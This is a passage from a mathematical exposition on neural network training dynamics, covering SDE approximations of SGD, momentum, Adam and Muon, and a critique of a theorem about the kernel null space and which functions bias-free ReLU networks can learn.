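The noise term in Itô's lemma is J applied to a random parameter change, so it always lies in the tangent span, but the curvature term may lie outside it. For example, at θ = 0 the one-parameter model f = θx + θ²x² has first derivative x and second derivative 2x² with respect to θ. Noise with variance q therefore adds ηqx² to the average output per unit time, although x² is outside the tangent span.

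Every mini-batch gradient is a combination of the training gradients ∇f(xₙ,θ), so SGD has no noise in parameter directions orthogonal to all of them. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) argues that a faithful SDE should preserve this degeneracy.

In the model θ₁ + θ₂x + θ₃²x², if θ₃ starts at zero, SGD never moves it, however noisy the batches are, and neither does gradient flow. A simplified SDE with the same noise variance q in every parameter would push θ₃ away from zero and start learning the parabola, so it would wrongly predict that noise lets SGD learn this direction.

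Averaging over runs can also make the null space look too small. If E[T_t] is the average of the operators from all runs at time t, then

⟨g, E[T_t]g⟩ = E[‖J_t*g‖²]

where J_t is the map J at the parameters Z_t. This is zero only if almost every run has g in its null space. A function can therefore be in the null space of many individual runs without being in the null space of the average. The expected output can even change in more than P directions at once, while no single run can do so to first order.

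### Momentum and the two-time kernel

SGD with momentum adds up past gradients with decreasing weights:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η(gₖ + βgₖ₋₁ + β²gₖ₋₂ + …)

Here gₖ is the mini-batch gradient at step k and β is between 0 and 1. If the gradient stays constant, each step becomes 1/(1 − β) times as long, or ten times for β = 0.9.

In the continuous version by Li, Tai and E, each step takes up √η of time, and the memory fades at the rate μ = (1 − β)/√η. The gradient and the noise change a velocity V_t, which in turn moves the parameters through dZ_t = V_t dt. The path of Z_t is then smooth enough for the ordinary chain rule. Solving for the velocity gives a sum of past gradients weighted by e^(−μ(t−s)), plus noise. Substituting this into the chain rule gives, for fixed μ,

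E[f(x,θₖ)] = f(x,θ₀) − (1/N) Σₙ E[∫₀^(k√η) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−μ(t−s)) K_ts(x,xₙ)ℓ'ₙ(s) ds dt] + O(√η)

An error at xₙ at time s contributes through the gradient at xₙ at time s and the gradient at x at the later time t.

Guo and colleagues give the same double integral but let time run to kη, set μ = (1 − β)/η and state an error of order η. On this time scale the integral needs an extra factor of 1/η, which their printed formula omits. When β = 0, momentum SGD is ordinary SGD, but the printed correction is only about η times the SGD correction.

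If the kernel stays fixed, momentum keeps the same modes. On average, the residual's coefficient c along a mode with eigenvalue λ follows the equation of a damped spring:

c'' + μc' + λc = 0

The error in a mode with eigenvalue λ oscillates as it shrinks if λ is greater than μ²/4. If λ = 0 and the velocity starts at zero, the error never changes. Momentum can greatly speed up the learning of slow modes. For example, the degree-4 harmonics in 100 dimensions need at least 1.6 million steps of plain gradient descent, but momentum with the best η and β reduces this minimum to about 2,500 full-batch steps.

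When the kernel changes during training, the modes no longer separate. The operator for the two-time kernel is T_ts = J_tJ_s*. Its adjoint, J_sJ_t*, swaps the two times, so T_ts is not self-adjoint in general and the spectral theorem for self-adjoint operators does not apply.

It may not have an eigenbasis at all. Take the model

f = sin θ + (1 − cos θ)√3 x

with x uniform on [−1,1]. Its derivative with respect to θ is 1 at θ = 0 and √3 x at θ = π/2. If training passes through these two values at times s and t, then

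T_ts g = ⟨1, g⟩√3 x

Applying this operator twice gives zero, so 0 is its only eigenvalue. But the operator is not zero, so its eigenfunctions cannot form a basis.

At time t, momentum changes the output by J_tV_t dt, which is in the current tangent span. But the velocity V_t comes from earlier gradients, so the parameters can keep moving even when the current residual is in the null space and gradient flow would stop.

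### RMSprop and Adam

RMSprop keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the gradient by the square root of that average. In continuous time, this puts a diagonal matrix D_t, called a preconditioner, into the SDE:

dZ_t = −D_t⁻¹(∇L dt + √η Q^½dW_t)

D_t = diag(S_t)^½ + εI, with S_t = μ∫₀ᵗ e^(−μ(t−s))[(∇L)² + diag(Q)] ds

The squares are taken entry by entry, ε is a small positive constant, and μ = (1 − β)/η, where β is now the decay rate of the running average. Following the same steps as for SGD gives the same formula with a weighted kernel:

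K_t^D(x,x') = ⟨∇f(x,Z_t), D_t⁻¹∇f(x',Z_t)⟩

The error is again of order η, provided that μ stays bounded as η shrinks. Guo and colleagues' printed theorem omits the square root in D_t, although their SDE and an intermediate step of their proof include it. Without the square root, making every gradient ten times larger would make the steps ten times smaller instead of leaving them unchanged (ignoring ε).

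Malladi and colleagues analyse a different limit, in which the noise is much larger than the average gradient. One step then advances time by η² instead of η, and the running average contains only the noise variance. The kernel weights in D_t therefore mostly reflect how noisy each parameter's gradient is when noise dominates, and otherwise also reflect the gradient's size.

Their limit predicts that the learning rate should grow as the square root of the batch size, with matching changes to β and ε. With this rule, the accuracy of RMSprop and Adam on CIFAR-10 differed by at most 3 percentage points between batch sizes of 256 and 8,192. They also note that if β stays fixed while η goes to zero, the running average covers only a tiny stretch of the parameters' path. The effects of gradient noise and gradient history then average out, and the method becomes deterministic sign descent, which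 moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient.

Adam uses both a memory of past gradients, with decay rate β₁, and a running average of squares, with decay rate β₂. Let c₁ = (1 − β₁)/η and c₂ = (1 − β₂)/η. The corrected formula is

E[f(x,θₖ)] = f(x,θ₀) − (1/N) Σₙ E[∫₀^(kη) b(t)(Mₙ(t) + (1 − β₁)K_t^D(x,xₙ)ℓ'ₙ(t)) dt] + O(√η)

Mₙ(t) = β₁c₁ ∫₀ᵗ e^(−c₁(t−s)) K_ts^D(x,xₙ)ℓ'ₙ(s) ds

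The two-time kernel K_ts^D uses the preconditioner and the gradient at x evaluated at time t, and the gradient at xₙ evaluated at time s. The factor b(t) = √(1 − e^(−c₂t))/(1 − e^(−c₁t)) corrects for both averages starting at zero. The ε in D_t is multiplied by √(1 − e^(−c₂t)).

The printed theorem also multiplies the second term by c₁, which does not follow from the SDE it starts from. With a constant gradient, the total weight on past and current gradients should approach 1, but with β₁ = 0.9 and η = 0.001, the printed weights approach a total of 10.9.

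Guo and colleagues can bound the error only by order √η, because the noise enters the memory and feeds back into the parameters. Malladi and colleagues' guarantee for Adam applies only after some positive time, because the correction factors change sharply during the first steps.

### Preconditioning keeps the null space

A preconditioned method has the operator T_D = JD⁻¹J*. If D is positive definite, so is D⁻¹, and for every function g

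⟨g, T_D g⟩ = ⟨J*g, D⁻¹J*g⟩

The right-hand side is zero exactly when J*g = 0, so T_D and T have the same null space. For a finite network, both operators also have the same range, the tangent span, which consists of everything orthogonal to that null space. Preconditioning therefore changes neither the tangent span nor the null space. If the kernel stays fixed, the null space stays fixed even as D_t changes.

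The eigenvalues do change, but the eigenvalues of D limit by how much. If those of D lie between d_min and d_max, the right-hand side above lies between ‖J*g‖²/d_max and ‖J*g‖²/d_min, so the i-th largest eigenvalue of T_D lies between λᵢ/d_max and λᵢ/d_min. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a common setting, a mode can become up to 100 million times faster, but a zero eigenvalue stays at zero.

For the straight line on [−1,1], setting D = diag(1, 1/3) gives both modes an eigenvalue of 1. The parabola's remainder x² − 1/3 stays in the null space.

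On [0,1], where 1 and x are not orthogonal, preconditioning also changes the eigenfunctions. With D = diag(1, 1/4), the two eigenvalues change from 1.27 and 0.066 to 2.18 and 0.15, and the leading eigenfunction changes from a multiple of 1 + 0.54x to a multiple of 1 + 2.36x. Training can still reach the same set of functions, all of them straight lines, but the error component it corrects fastest is now a different line.

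### Sign descent and Muon

Sign descent and Muon transform the gradient nonlinearly instead of multiplying it by a fixed matrix. Muon sets all nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to 1, which keeps the singular directions but makes the step equally large in each of them. Practical versions do this approximately and add momentum. Both updates are nonlinear functions of the residual, so neither method as a whole has a linear operator or, in general, a fixed set of modes.

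The tangent span still limits how one small step can change the output. Under any update rule, a parameter change v changes the output by Jv plus terms of order ‖v‖², and Jv is in the tangent span by definition. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, prove a version of this for deep linear networks, whose output matrix is a product of weight matrices. In continuous time, the product changes by the sum of the layer updates, each multiplied by the other layers, for any optimiser.

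Finite steps add terms outside the span. In the model θx + θ²x², a step of size η from θ = 0 changes the output by ηx + η²x², and the x² term is outside the span. Over a fixed total training time, the number of steps is proportional to 1/η, so these terms of order η² add up to order η. In a product of two weight matrices, the second-order term is the product of their updates.

Without momentum, these methods also stop at the same residuals as gradient flow. Gradient flow reduces the full population loss at a rate equal to the sum of the squared gradient entries. For sign descent, the rate is the sum of their absolute values, and for Muon it is the sum of the singular values of the gradient matrices. Each rate is zero only if the whole gradient J*Δ is zero, which means the residual is in the null space.

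When data are limited, the optimiser can still change what the network predicts. If the straight line starts from zero and is trained on a single example at x = ½ with target 1, gradient flow ends at 0.8 + 0.4x and sign descent ends at (2/3)(1 + x). Both lines fit the example, but at x = −1 gradient flow's line predicts 0.4 and sign descent's predicts 0.

### How the optimiser changes the speeds

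The optimiser matters most for directions that are close to the null space but not in it. In the earlier model θ₁ + θ₂x + θ₃²x², suppose the line has settled at 1/3 while θ₃ is only 0.000001. Gradient flow needs a time of about 65 to raise θ₃ to 0.1, because its speed is proportional to θ₃. Sign descent moves at full speed from the start and needs a time of only 0.1. If θ₃ is exactly zero, neither method moves it.

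Sabanayagam and Lucey found the same effect in deep linear networks that start with equally strong layers aligned with the target. The kernel moves in these networks, but each singular value of the output matrix still evolves on its own. With two layers, a singular value σ with target m follows

dσ/dt = 2σ(m − σ) under gradient flow

dσ/dt = 2√σ under Muon, until σ reaches m

If σ starts at 0.0001, gradient flow reaches half of a target of 1 at time 4.6 and half of a target of 0.1 at time 34.5. Muon reaches the same points at times 0.70 and 0.21. Gradient flow learns the stronger component first, while Muon finishes the weaker one first because its σ has less distance to cover.

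Muon also removes unwanted components faster. If the target is zero, gradient flow takes time 5,000 to halve σ from 0.0001, while Muon brings it to zero in time 0.01. Adaptive methods can lose this advantage when gradients are small. In Sabanayagam and Lucey's simplified version of Adam, once the gradient is well below ε, the division no longer rescales it and training slows down as it does under gradient descent.

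In their analysis, sign descent matches Muon only because the singular directions line up with individual parameters. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in matrix factorisation. It proves that if Muon runs without momentum and its learning rate shrinks geometrically, the number of steps it needs does not depend on κ, the ratio of the matrix's largest to smallest nonzero eigenvalue. For some matrices, sign descent needs at least (κ − 1)/4 steps to reach high accuracy, and gradient descent also needs a number of steps that grows at least linearly with κ. Sign descent rescales individual parameters, so it cannot in general equalise directions that mix many of them.

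These results use full gradients. *Phases of Muon* (Paquette, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) studies mini-batches in matrix-valued linear regression, where the gradient kernel is fixed. With large batches, Muon acts as a square-root preconditioner, so two directions whose eigenvalues differ by a factor of 10,000 are learned at speeds that differ by a factor of about 100. Sign descent has no such preconditioning effect for generic data covariances.

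Small batches weaken Muon because their gradients resolve only some of the modes. The effective batch size is B(1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 times the actual batch size B at β = 0.9. Muon speeds up the whole spectrum only when this is at least comparable to the dimension of the weight matrix. Muon is faster than sign descent when the data variances fall steeply and the target has enough weight in the weaker directions. Sign descent is faster when the variances are nearly equal. In between, the faster method depends on how low the loss has to go.

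## The null space: what it means to call a direction unlearnable

Changing the optimiser doesn't change the null space, so the null space limits what any small step can correct. Guo and colleagues make the stronger claim that the null space also accounts for the trained network's error on new inputs. Part of this claim is an identity that holds for every differentiable model. The rest depends on a theorem whose proof has a gap, and on which parameters we use to compute the null space.

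### What a stopped run tells us

Recall that T = JJ* and that the population gradient is −J*Δ, so

‖∇L‖² = ‖J*Δ‖² = ⟨Δ, TΔ⟩

The gradient therefore vanishes exactly when TΔ = 0, so a final residual in the null space means that gradient flow has stopped. This is true at saddle points and poor local minima as well as at the best possible fit, so it can't explain why training stopped where it did.

Knowing that a direction is in the null space can explain little, because the null space depends on the parameters. Two settings that produce the same function can have different null spaces. For example, if the model θ₁ + θ₂x + θ₃θ₄x² starts with all four parameters at zero and the target is x² on [−1,1], gradient flow stops at the constant 1/3, with the residual x² − 1/3 in the null space. Changing θ₃ to 1 leaves the function the same, because θ₄ is still zero, but the derivative with respect to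 θ₄ becomes x², and the residual is no longer in the null space.

In *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) call stationary points like the first one spurious because they come from the parameterisation. At a pure stationary point, the function itself is stationary among the functions the model can express, so every other setting that produces it is stationary too. They prove that a stationary point is a saddle if non-stationary settings that produce the same function exist arbitrarily close to it. Here, θ₃ = 0.001 and any smaller nonzero value are non-stationary. They also show that in deep linear networks trained with a smooth convex loss, every non-global local minimum is pure.

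We can use the identity to describe the function a network computes when training stops. Most networks end in a linear layer with trainable weights, so the output is a linear combination of that layer's derivative functions and lies in the tangent span. At a stationary point the residual is orthogonal to this span, so the trained network is the projection of the target onto its own tangent span. But finding the span requires the final parameters, so we can't use this description to predict the result of training.

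Weight decay breaks the identity. It adds (δ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where δ is a small positive constant, and training then stops when J*Δ = δθ instead of J*Δ = 0. Suppose that multiplying every parameter by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^H, as in a ReLU network with H layers and no biases. Euler's theorem for such functions gives Jθ = Hf, so TΔ = δHf. Solving for the residual, the fraction of the target that remains as error along mode i is

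δH/(λᵢ + δH)

For the straight line, H is 1. With δ = 0.1, weight decay leaves 9% of the constant mode and 23% of the slope mode unlearned, although both have positive eigenvalues. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives such persistent residuals at the training inputs and argues that they drive later changes in the kernel. It also notes that biases, normalisation and standard attention generally break the scaling rule.

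### The premises of Theorem 3.8

Guo and colleagues' Theorem 3.8 concerns the random process Z that approximates SGD. Let S be the time when training ends, Δ_S the residual at the parameters Z_S, and T_S the operator there. The theorem says that as the learning rate η goes to zero, the probability that Δ_S lies within ε of the null space of T_S tends to 1, for every ε > 0. It has four premises:

- **Smoothness.** Inputs come from a closed and bounded region. The output is continuous in the input and twice continuously differentiable in the parameters, which rules out ReLU.
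- **Weak approximation.** The process Z matches SGD on average, up to an error of order η.
- **Stationarity.** At time S, the average loss changes at a rate of order η or less.
- **Squared loss.** With another loss, the function that enters the null space when training stops is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which in general is not proportional to the residual.

The proof applies Itô's lemma to the squared error at each input, then averages over inputs and runs. With the loss ½‖Δ‖², this gives

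dE‖Δ_t‖²/dt = −2E⟨Δ_t, T_tΔ_t⟩ + O(η)

Guo and colleagues omit the ½, so their factor should be −4, but they print +4. Since ⟨Δ, TΔ⟩ is never negative, the printed equation would imply that training increases the error. The sign error occurs when they collect the terms containing f* − f. It does not affect the rest of the argument, because the next step sets the left-hand side to zero.

By the stationarity premise, E⟨Δ_S, T_SΔ_S⟩ is then of order η. This is the average of ‖T_S^½Δ_S‖², so by Markov's inequality ‖T_S^½Δ_S‖ is close to zero in most runs. These steps are correct, but they only restate the premise. The quantity ⟨Δ, TΔ⟩ is the squared gradient, and assuming that the average loss has almost stopped changing amounts to assuming that the average squared gradient is small.

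It is also unclear which loss the theorem covers. Guo and colleagues introduce it for SGD on N examples, and their SGD formula sums over those examples, but midway through the proof the loss becomes an average over ρ. The two agree on average if every batch contains new inputs, but not if training reuses a fixed dataset. Suppose we fit the straight line to the parabola at x = −1 and x = 1 only. Training ends at the constant 1 with no training error. The residual x² − 1 has average −2/3, so it is not orthogonal to the constant function and is therefore not in the null space.

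Another problem is that the stationarity premise fails for almost every starting point if S stays fixed while η goes to zero. The noise vanishes in this limit, and the random path approaches gradient flow, which never reaches a stationary point of a smooth loss in finite time unless it starts at one. For the premise to hold, S has to grow as η shrinks. For example, when only an intercept is trained on x², the squared gradient under gradient flow is e^(−2t)/9, which falls below η at about t = 2.4 for η = 0.001 and t = 5.8 for η = 0.000001.

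The increase in S is small here, but the constant in the weak approximation bound depends on S and may grow quickly. The proof uses only Z, so this matters only when we carry the result over to SGD. The squared gradient is a smooth function of the parameters, so its average carries over, provided the approximation error still goes to zero as S grows.

### When a small gradient leaves a large error

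The last step of the proof goes from a small ‖T_S^½Δ_S‖ to a residual near the null space. This step fails without a further condition. If the residual has coefficients cᵢ along the modes, then

‖T^½Δ‖² = Σλᵢcᵢ²

while the squared distance from Δ to the null space is the sum of cᵢ² over the modes with positive eigenvalues. The first sum gives little weight to errors along slow modes. If Δ is the single mode φᵢ, the first sum is λᵢ and the squared distance is 1. When infinitely many eigenvalues are positive, they tend to zero, so we can make the first sum as small as we like while the distance stays at 1. In the infinitely wide network of switching units on [0,1], the hundredth mode has an eigenvalue of about 0.00001, and a residual equal to that mode is still at distance 1 from the null space.

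A finite network has finitely many positive eigenvalues at any given θ, so one of them is the smallest. But this smallest eigenvalue can shrink towards zero during training. Take the one-parameter model θ²x², with target −x² and x uniform on [−1,1]. The residual is −(1 + θ²)x² and the derivative is 2θx², so gradient flow gives

dθ/dt = −(2/5)θ(1 + θ²)

Starting from θ = 1, the parameter shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The only mode with a positive eigenvalue is a multiple of x², and the whole residual lies along it.

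| Quantity | t = 0 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 0.013 |
| Positive eigenvalue, 4θ²/5 | 0.8 | 0.00013 |
| Squared gradient | 0.64 | 0.00003 |
| Distance from the residual to the null space | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The distance never falls below 1/√5, or about 0.447. SGD behaves the same way. For η below ¼, each step multiplies θ by a positive number no greater than 1, so θ never becomes zero. If S grows slowly enough to meet the other premises and fast enough for stationarity, the probability that the residual lies within 0.4 of the null space is 0 for every small η, whereas by the theorem it should tend to 1.

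At the limit θ = 0 the operator T is zero, so its null space contains every function, including the residual Δ, and TΔ = 0 holds. But the residual does not approach the operator's null spaces during training, because the null space changes abruptly at the limit.

### What survives of the theorem

A lower bound on the eigenvalues closes the gap. Suppose that, with probability tending to 1, every positive eigenvalue of T_S is at least some fixed m > 0. Then

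distance from Δ_S to the null space ≤ ‖∇L‖/√m

and if the average squared gradient is of order η, this distance is typically of order √(η/m). We still need population gradients and a run long enough to become stationary. A finite model that is linear in its parameters, such as the straight line, meets the eigenvalue condition, because its kernel never changes.

Without the lower bound, a weaker conclusion still holds. For any threshold m > 0, the residual's total energy along modes with eigenvalues of at least m is at most ‖∇L‖²/m. If the squared gradient norm is 0.0001, the modes with eigenvalues of at least 0.01 have a total energy of at most 0.01. The rest of the error lies in slower modes or in the null space, and we can't determine from the gradient how it divides between them. This version is also closer to practice, where training stops before the gradient reaches zero.

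Guo and colleagues conclude that the generalisation error is driven by the energy of the target in the null modes. This holds for a network with a trained linear output layer at an exact stationary point, because the network's output has no null-space component. But T_S depends on η and the random path, so the theorem compares each run's residual with that run's own null space. The model θ₁ + θ₂x + θ₃θ₄x² learns the parabola completely if θ₃ and θ₄ start at 0.01, so the null space at the end of the run from zero gives no information about what the architecture can learn from another start.

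### Momentary and permanent null spaces

The momentary null space, which we have used so far, consists of the functions orthogonal to every derivative ∂f/∂θᵢ at one setting of θ. An error in it may become correctable if the derivatives change later in training. The permanent null space consists of the functions that are in the momentary null space at every θ.

The permanent null space consists of the functions orthogonal to every difference f(·,θ′) − f(·,θ) between two functions the network can express, so we can find it without calculating any derivatives.

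To prove this, suppose first that g is in the permanent null space and that the parameters move along the straight line from θ to θ′. At every point on the line, ⟨g, f⟩ changes at the rate ⟨g, J(θ′ − θ)⟩, which is zero because J(θ′ − θ) is a linear combination of the derivatives ∂f/∂θᵢ at that point. So ⟨g, f⟩ is the same at both ends, and g is orthogonal to f(·,θ′) − f(·,θ). Conversely, suppose g is orthogonal to every such difference. Then ⟨g, f(·,θ)⟩ is the same for every θ, so its derivative with respect to each θᵢ, which is ⟨g, ∂f/∂θᵢ⟩, is zero. Therefore g is in the momentary null space at every θ.

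Every parameter setting gives the output the same coefficient along a permanent null direction, so no optimiser, learning rate, starting point or amount of noise can change the residual's coefficient along that direction. This is much stronger than the momentary version, which restricts only the first-order effect of a small step.

The permanent null space is trivial (it contains only the zero function) for most architectures in use. If the network can express the zero function, a permanent null direction is orthogonal to every function the network can express, and so to all their linear combinations. A linear combination of two-layer networks is a wider two-layer network, so a network with one hidden unit, a·max(0, w·x + b), has the same permanent null space as arbitrarily wide networks of its type. With biases, those wide networks can approximate any function in L²(ρ) when the inputs are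 bounded, so only the zero function is orthogonal to all of them.

The one-unit network can't learn most functions. For inputs x in a continuous range, its momentary null space is infinite-dimensional at every θ, but no nonzero function belongs to all of these null spaces. So training may fail to learn a function outside the permanent null space, and the network may not even be able to represent it. For example, the model θ²x² can't represent −x², although ⟨x², f⟩ changes with θ.

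In an infinitely wide two-layer network, the momentary and permanent null spaces coincide at the start of training, provided the random starting weights can take any value. The limiting kernel averages over all possible hidden units, so a function with eigenvalue zero must be orthogonal to the derivatives of almost every one of them. By the proof above, it is also orthogonal to every function the network can express. So if a mode of such a network's NTK has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, finite networks of the same type cannot learn it either, whether or not they train lazily.

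### Two-layer ReLU networks without biases

The zeros for odd frequencies on the circle are of this permanent kind. They follow from

max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2

Applying this to each hidden unit of a two-layer network without biases gives

Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x) = ½(Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ)·x + ½Σⱼ aⱼ|wⱼ·x|

The first term is linear in x. The second is even, so it has the same value at x and −x. The network is therefore a linear function plus an even function, whatever its width and weights. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) point out in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* that this means the only odd functions it can express are linear ones. They also show that under certain symmetry conditions on the data, such a network learns exactly as a linear network does.

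If the input distribution gives equal weight to x and −x, odd functions are orthogonal to even ones, so any odd function that is also orthogonal to the linear functions is in the permanent null space. On a sphere with uniform inputs, this includes all the harmonics of degree 3, 5, 7 and so on. Basri and colleagues prove the same exclusion by integrating a single unit against each harmonic. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) finds the same zeros in the kernel when the output layer is trained too. Similarly, for Gaussian inputs, where the natural basis is the Hermite polynomials, *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) calculates that the ReLU function's coefficients vanish at every odd degree above 1.

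Ju, Lin and Shroff (2021), in *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models*, tested the exclusion with 50 slightly noisy samples from the circle. They used a linearised two-layer network without biases that fits its training data exactly. As they added neurons, the test error fell well below that of always predicting zero when the target contained the frequencies 0, 1, 2 and 4. For a target with frequencies 3, 5, 7 and 9, the error stayed above that baseline, and the network without linearisation, trained by gradient descent, appeared to follow the same trend.

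The permanent null space explains why the error exceeds the baseline. The target is orthogonal to everything the network can express, so by Pythagoras the squared test error is

‖f* − f‖² = ‖f*‖² + ‖f‖²

Predicting zero is the best the network can do, and everything it learns from the training samples adds to the error.

Ju and colleagues go too far when they apply this to powers. They class (x·a)³ as unlearnable, where a is a fixed direction, and say that its distance from the learnable functions equals its full length. But on the circle,

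cos³φ = (3cos φ + cos 3φ)/4

and the network can learn the cos φ part, which holds 90% of the energy. On spheres of higher dimension the learnable share falls towards 60% but never below it. An odd power is therefore a mixture of learnable and null directions, and only the null part sets a floor on the error.

The exclusion also depends on the data. If all the inputs have non-negative coordinates, as pixel brightnesses do, no nonzero input is the negative of another. We can then extend any function of these inputs to an even function by giving −x the same value as x. So for inputs of equal length, the permanent null space is trivial, even though the network has no biases. Some of these functions may still be slow to learn, because a trivial null space doesn't rule out very small eigenvalues.

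### Restoring the missing directions

Either biases or a second hidden layer removes the exclusion. With biases, the network is still a linear plus an even function of the extended input (x, 1), but (x, 1) and (−x, 1) are not negatives of each other, so evenness no longer relates their outputs. For instance, writing u for x·a,

u³ = [(u + 1)⁴ − (u − 1)⁴ − 8u]/8

Both fourth powers are even functions of the extended input, and 8u is linear, so the cubic is no longer excluded. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves that the NTK of a ReLU network with biases and two or more layers has no zero eigenvalues on the sphere.

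For the second hidden layer, consider the function

max(0, x₁ − |x₂|) − max(0, −x₁ − |x₂|)

A first layer without biases can compute x₁ and |x₂|, and a second can compute the two outer ReLUs. The resulting function is odd but not linear. On the circle, its inner product with cos 3φ is 1/(2π), or about 0.16, so cos 3φ is outside the permanent null space of any network that can express this function. This is consistent with the earlier result of Basri and colleagues for a depth-10 network without biases.

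Biases remove the exclusion on bounded inputs, but part of it remains when the inputs are unbounded. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) considers points in three dimensions, each labeled by the product of the signs of its coordinates. Far from the origin, a network's biases become negligible compared with its weighted inputs, so a network with one hidden layer again approaches the sum of a linear function and an even function. The correct labels at x and −x, however, are opposite. The paper uses these two facts to prove that no network with one hidden layer can label all the points correctly, however many units it has, and that the task needs two hidden layers.

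### Invariance built into an architecture

Architectures often have permanent null directions by design. Suppose a transformation R of the inputs leaves the input distribution unchanged and also leaves the network's output f unchanged for any parameters θ. If a function g satisfies g(Rx) = −g(x), then replacing x with Rx inside the average gives ⟨g, f⟩ = −⟨g, f⟩, so the inner product is zero at every θ. More generally, for a group of such transformations, any function that averages to zero over the group is in the permanent null space.

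A network that processes two numbers separately with the same weights and adds the results can't distinguish (x₁, x₂) from (x₂, x₁). If the two numbers are independent and have the same distribution, x₁ − x₂ is in the permanent null space. Suppose the target is x₁, with both numbers uniform on [−1,1]. Splitting it as

x₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2

divides its energy of 1/3 equally, so half of the target is permanently out of reach. Similarly, a convolutional network that wraps around at the image edges and averages its last feature map over all positions gives the same output when the image shifts by a whole number of pixels (if it has no layers that skip positions). It can learn what an image contains but not where the object is.

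These null directions don't limit learning when the target has the same invariance, because the target then has no component in them. The null space also depends on the data, as in the case without biases. If x₁ is always larger than x₂, then x₁ − x₂ equals |x₁ − x₂|, which a network that ignores the order of its inputs may well be able to learn.

Some functions remain unlearnable however deep the network is. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c, so the output is the input's length r times a function of its direction. Suppose the inputs have random directions and r is uniform on [0,1], independently of direction. Since the average of r(r² − ¾r) is ¼ − ¼ = 0, the function r² − ¾r is orthogonal to every function such a network can express.

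### How many directions a ReLU network has

Most directions that a finite network can't correct at a given moment are null only temporarily. In *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) use the functional dimension at θ to count the directions the network can correct. Each finite set of inputs where the derivatives exist gives a matrix whose rows are the parameter gradients at those inputs. The functional dimension is the largest rank of this matrix over all such sets. They show that it is also the largest rank of the corresponding table of kernel values. If ρ gives positive probability to every region of the input space, the functional dimension is the rank of T, which is the number of modes with positive eigenvalues.

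The functional dimension of a network with hidden layers is always smaller than its number of parameters. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the function unchanged. Each hidden unit therefore adds one direction in parameter space that has no effect on the function, so the functional dimension is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. This reduction is small in a large network. For example, a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and a single output has 1,787,001 parameters and a functional dimension of at most 1,785,001.

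At a particular θ, the loss of dimension can be much larger. Grigsby and colleagues analyze a seven-parameter network with one input, two hidden units and a ReLU on its single output. In one region of parameter space, the network computes a function with two bends. The positions of the bends, two slopes and a vertical offset determine this function, so the functional dimension is 5, the maximum. In another region, the output ReLU hides the effect of one hidden unit, and the function is zero up to a single bend and then a straight line. Two numbers determine it, so the network can correct errors in only two directions. A hidden unit that stays off at every input, even after small parameter changes, also keeps the functional dimension below the maximum.

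The rank also varies in linear networks, where no units switch off. Trager and colleagues give a formula for it. For two 10 × 10 matrices that both have rank r, the product can change in 20r − r² directions. This is 100 when both matrices have full rank, 75 when r = 5, and 19 when r = 1, although there are 200 parameters in every case.

To see how often ReLU networks fall short of the maximum, *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) estimated the functional dimension at 5,000 parameter settings for each of several architectures. This is the share that reached the maximum:

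| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Wider networks reached the maximum more often and deeper networks less often. The table shows that the parameter count minus the number of hidden units is often an overestimate, even before training starts. We can't infer how many directions a large network loses, because these networks are tiny and the table doesn't record how far short of the maximum the others fell.

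The functional dimension counts only first-order changes. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) compares it with a second count that allows for higher-order effects. This second count is the largest number of inputs at which arbitrarily small parameter changes can push the outputs up or down in every combination. For almost every θ, it is at least as large as the functional dimension when both use the same finite set of inputs.

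The choice of inputs matters because a small set may not reveal every direction. With one output and N inputs, the gradient matrix has N rows, so its rank can't exceed N. Grigsby and colleagues point out that when a network has far more parameters than training examples, the training set is unlikely to reach the full functional dimension.

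## Finite training data: the Gram matrix is not the operator

With N training examples, gradient flow averages over the samples instead of over ρ. At every input x, the residual then follows dΔ/dt = −T_NΔ, where

(T_N g)(x) = (1/N) Σₙ K(x,xₙ)g(xₙ)

T_N is the integral operator for the distribution that puts probability 1/N on each training input. The residuals at the N training inputs form a vector v that satisfies dv/dt = −(1/N)Gv, where G is the Gram matrix, the N × N table of kernel values K(xₙ,xₘ). T_N and G/N have the same nonzero eigenvalues. For a fixed function g, T_N g(x) approaches Tg(x) as N grows, by the law of large numbers.

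For the straight line with N evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1, the positive eigenvalues of G/N are 1 and (N + 1)/(3(N − 1)). The second is 1 for two inputs, 0.4 for eleven and 0.34 for 101, and it approaches the operator's eigenvalue of 1/3 as N grows. The other N − 2 eigenvalues are zero because a line has only two parameters.

When a network has more parameters than samples, the N gradients at its training inputs are usually linearly independent, so G has no zero eigenvalue. With a fixed kernel, the training error then goes to zero for any labels, including samples of a function in the null space of T.

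This is possible because T_N has its own null space. When G is invertible, T_N sends a function to zero exactly when the function is zero at every training input. Neither null space contains the other. Training does not reduce an error that is zero at every sample, even if it lies along the fastest mode of T. A null function of T usually has nonzero values at the samples, and training will fit them.

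### Fifty-one samples of cos 3φ

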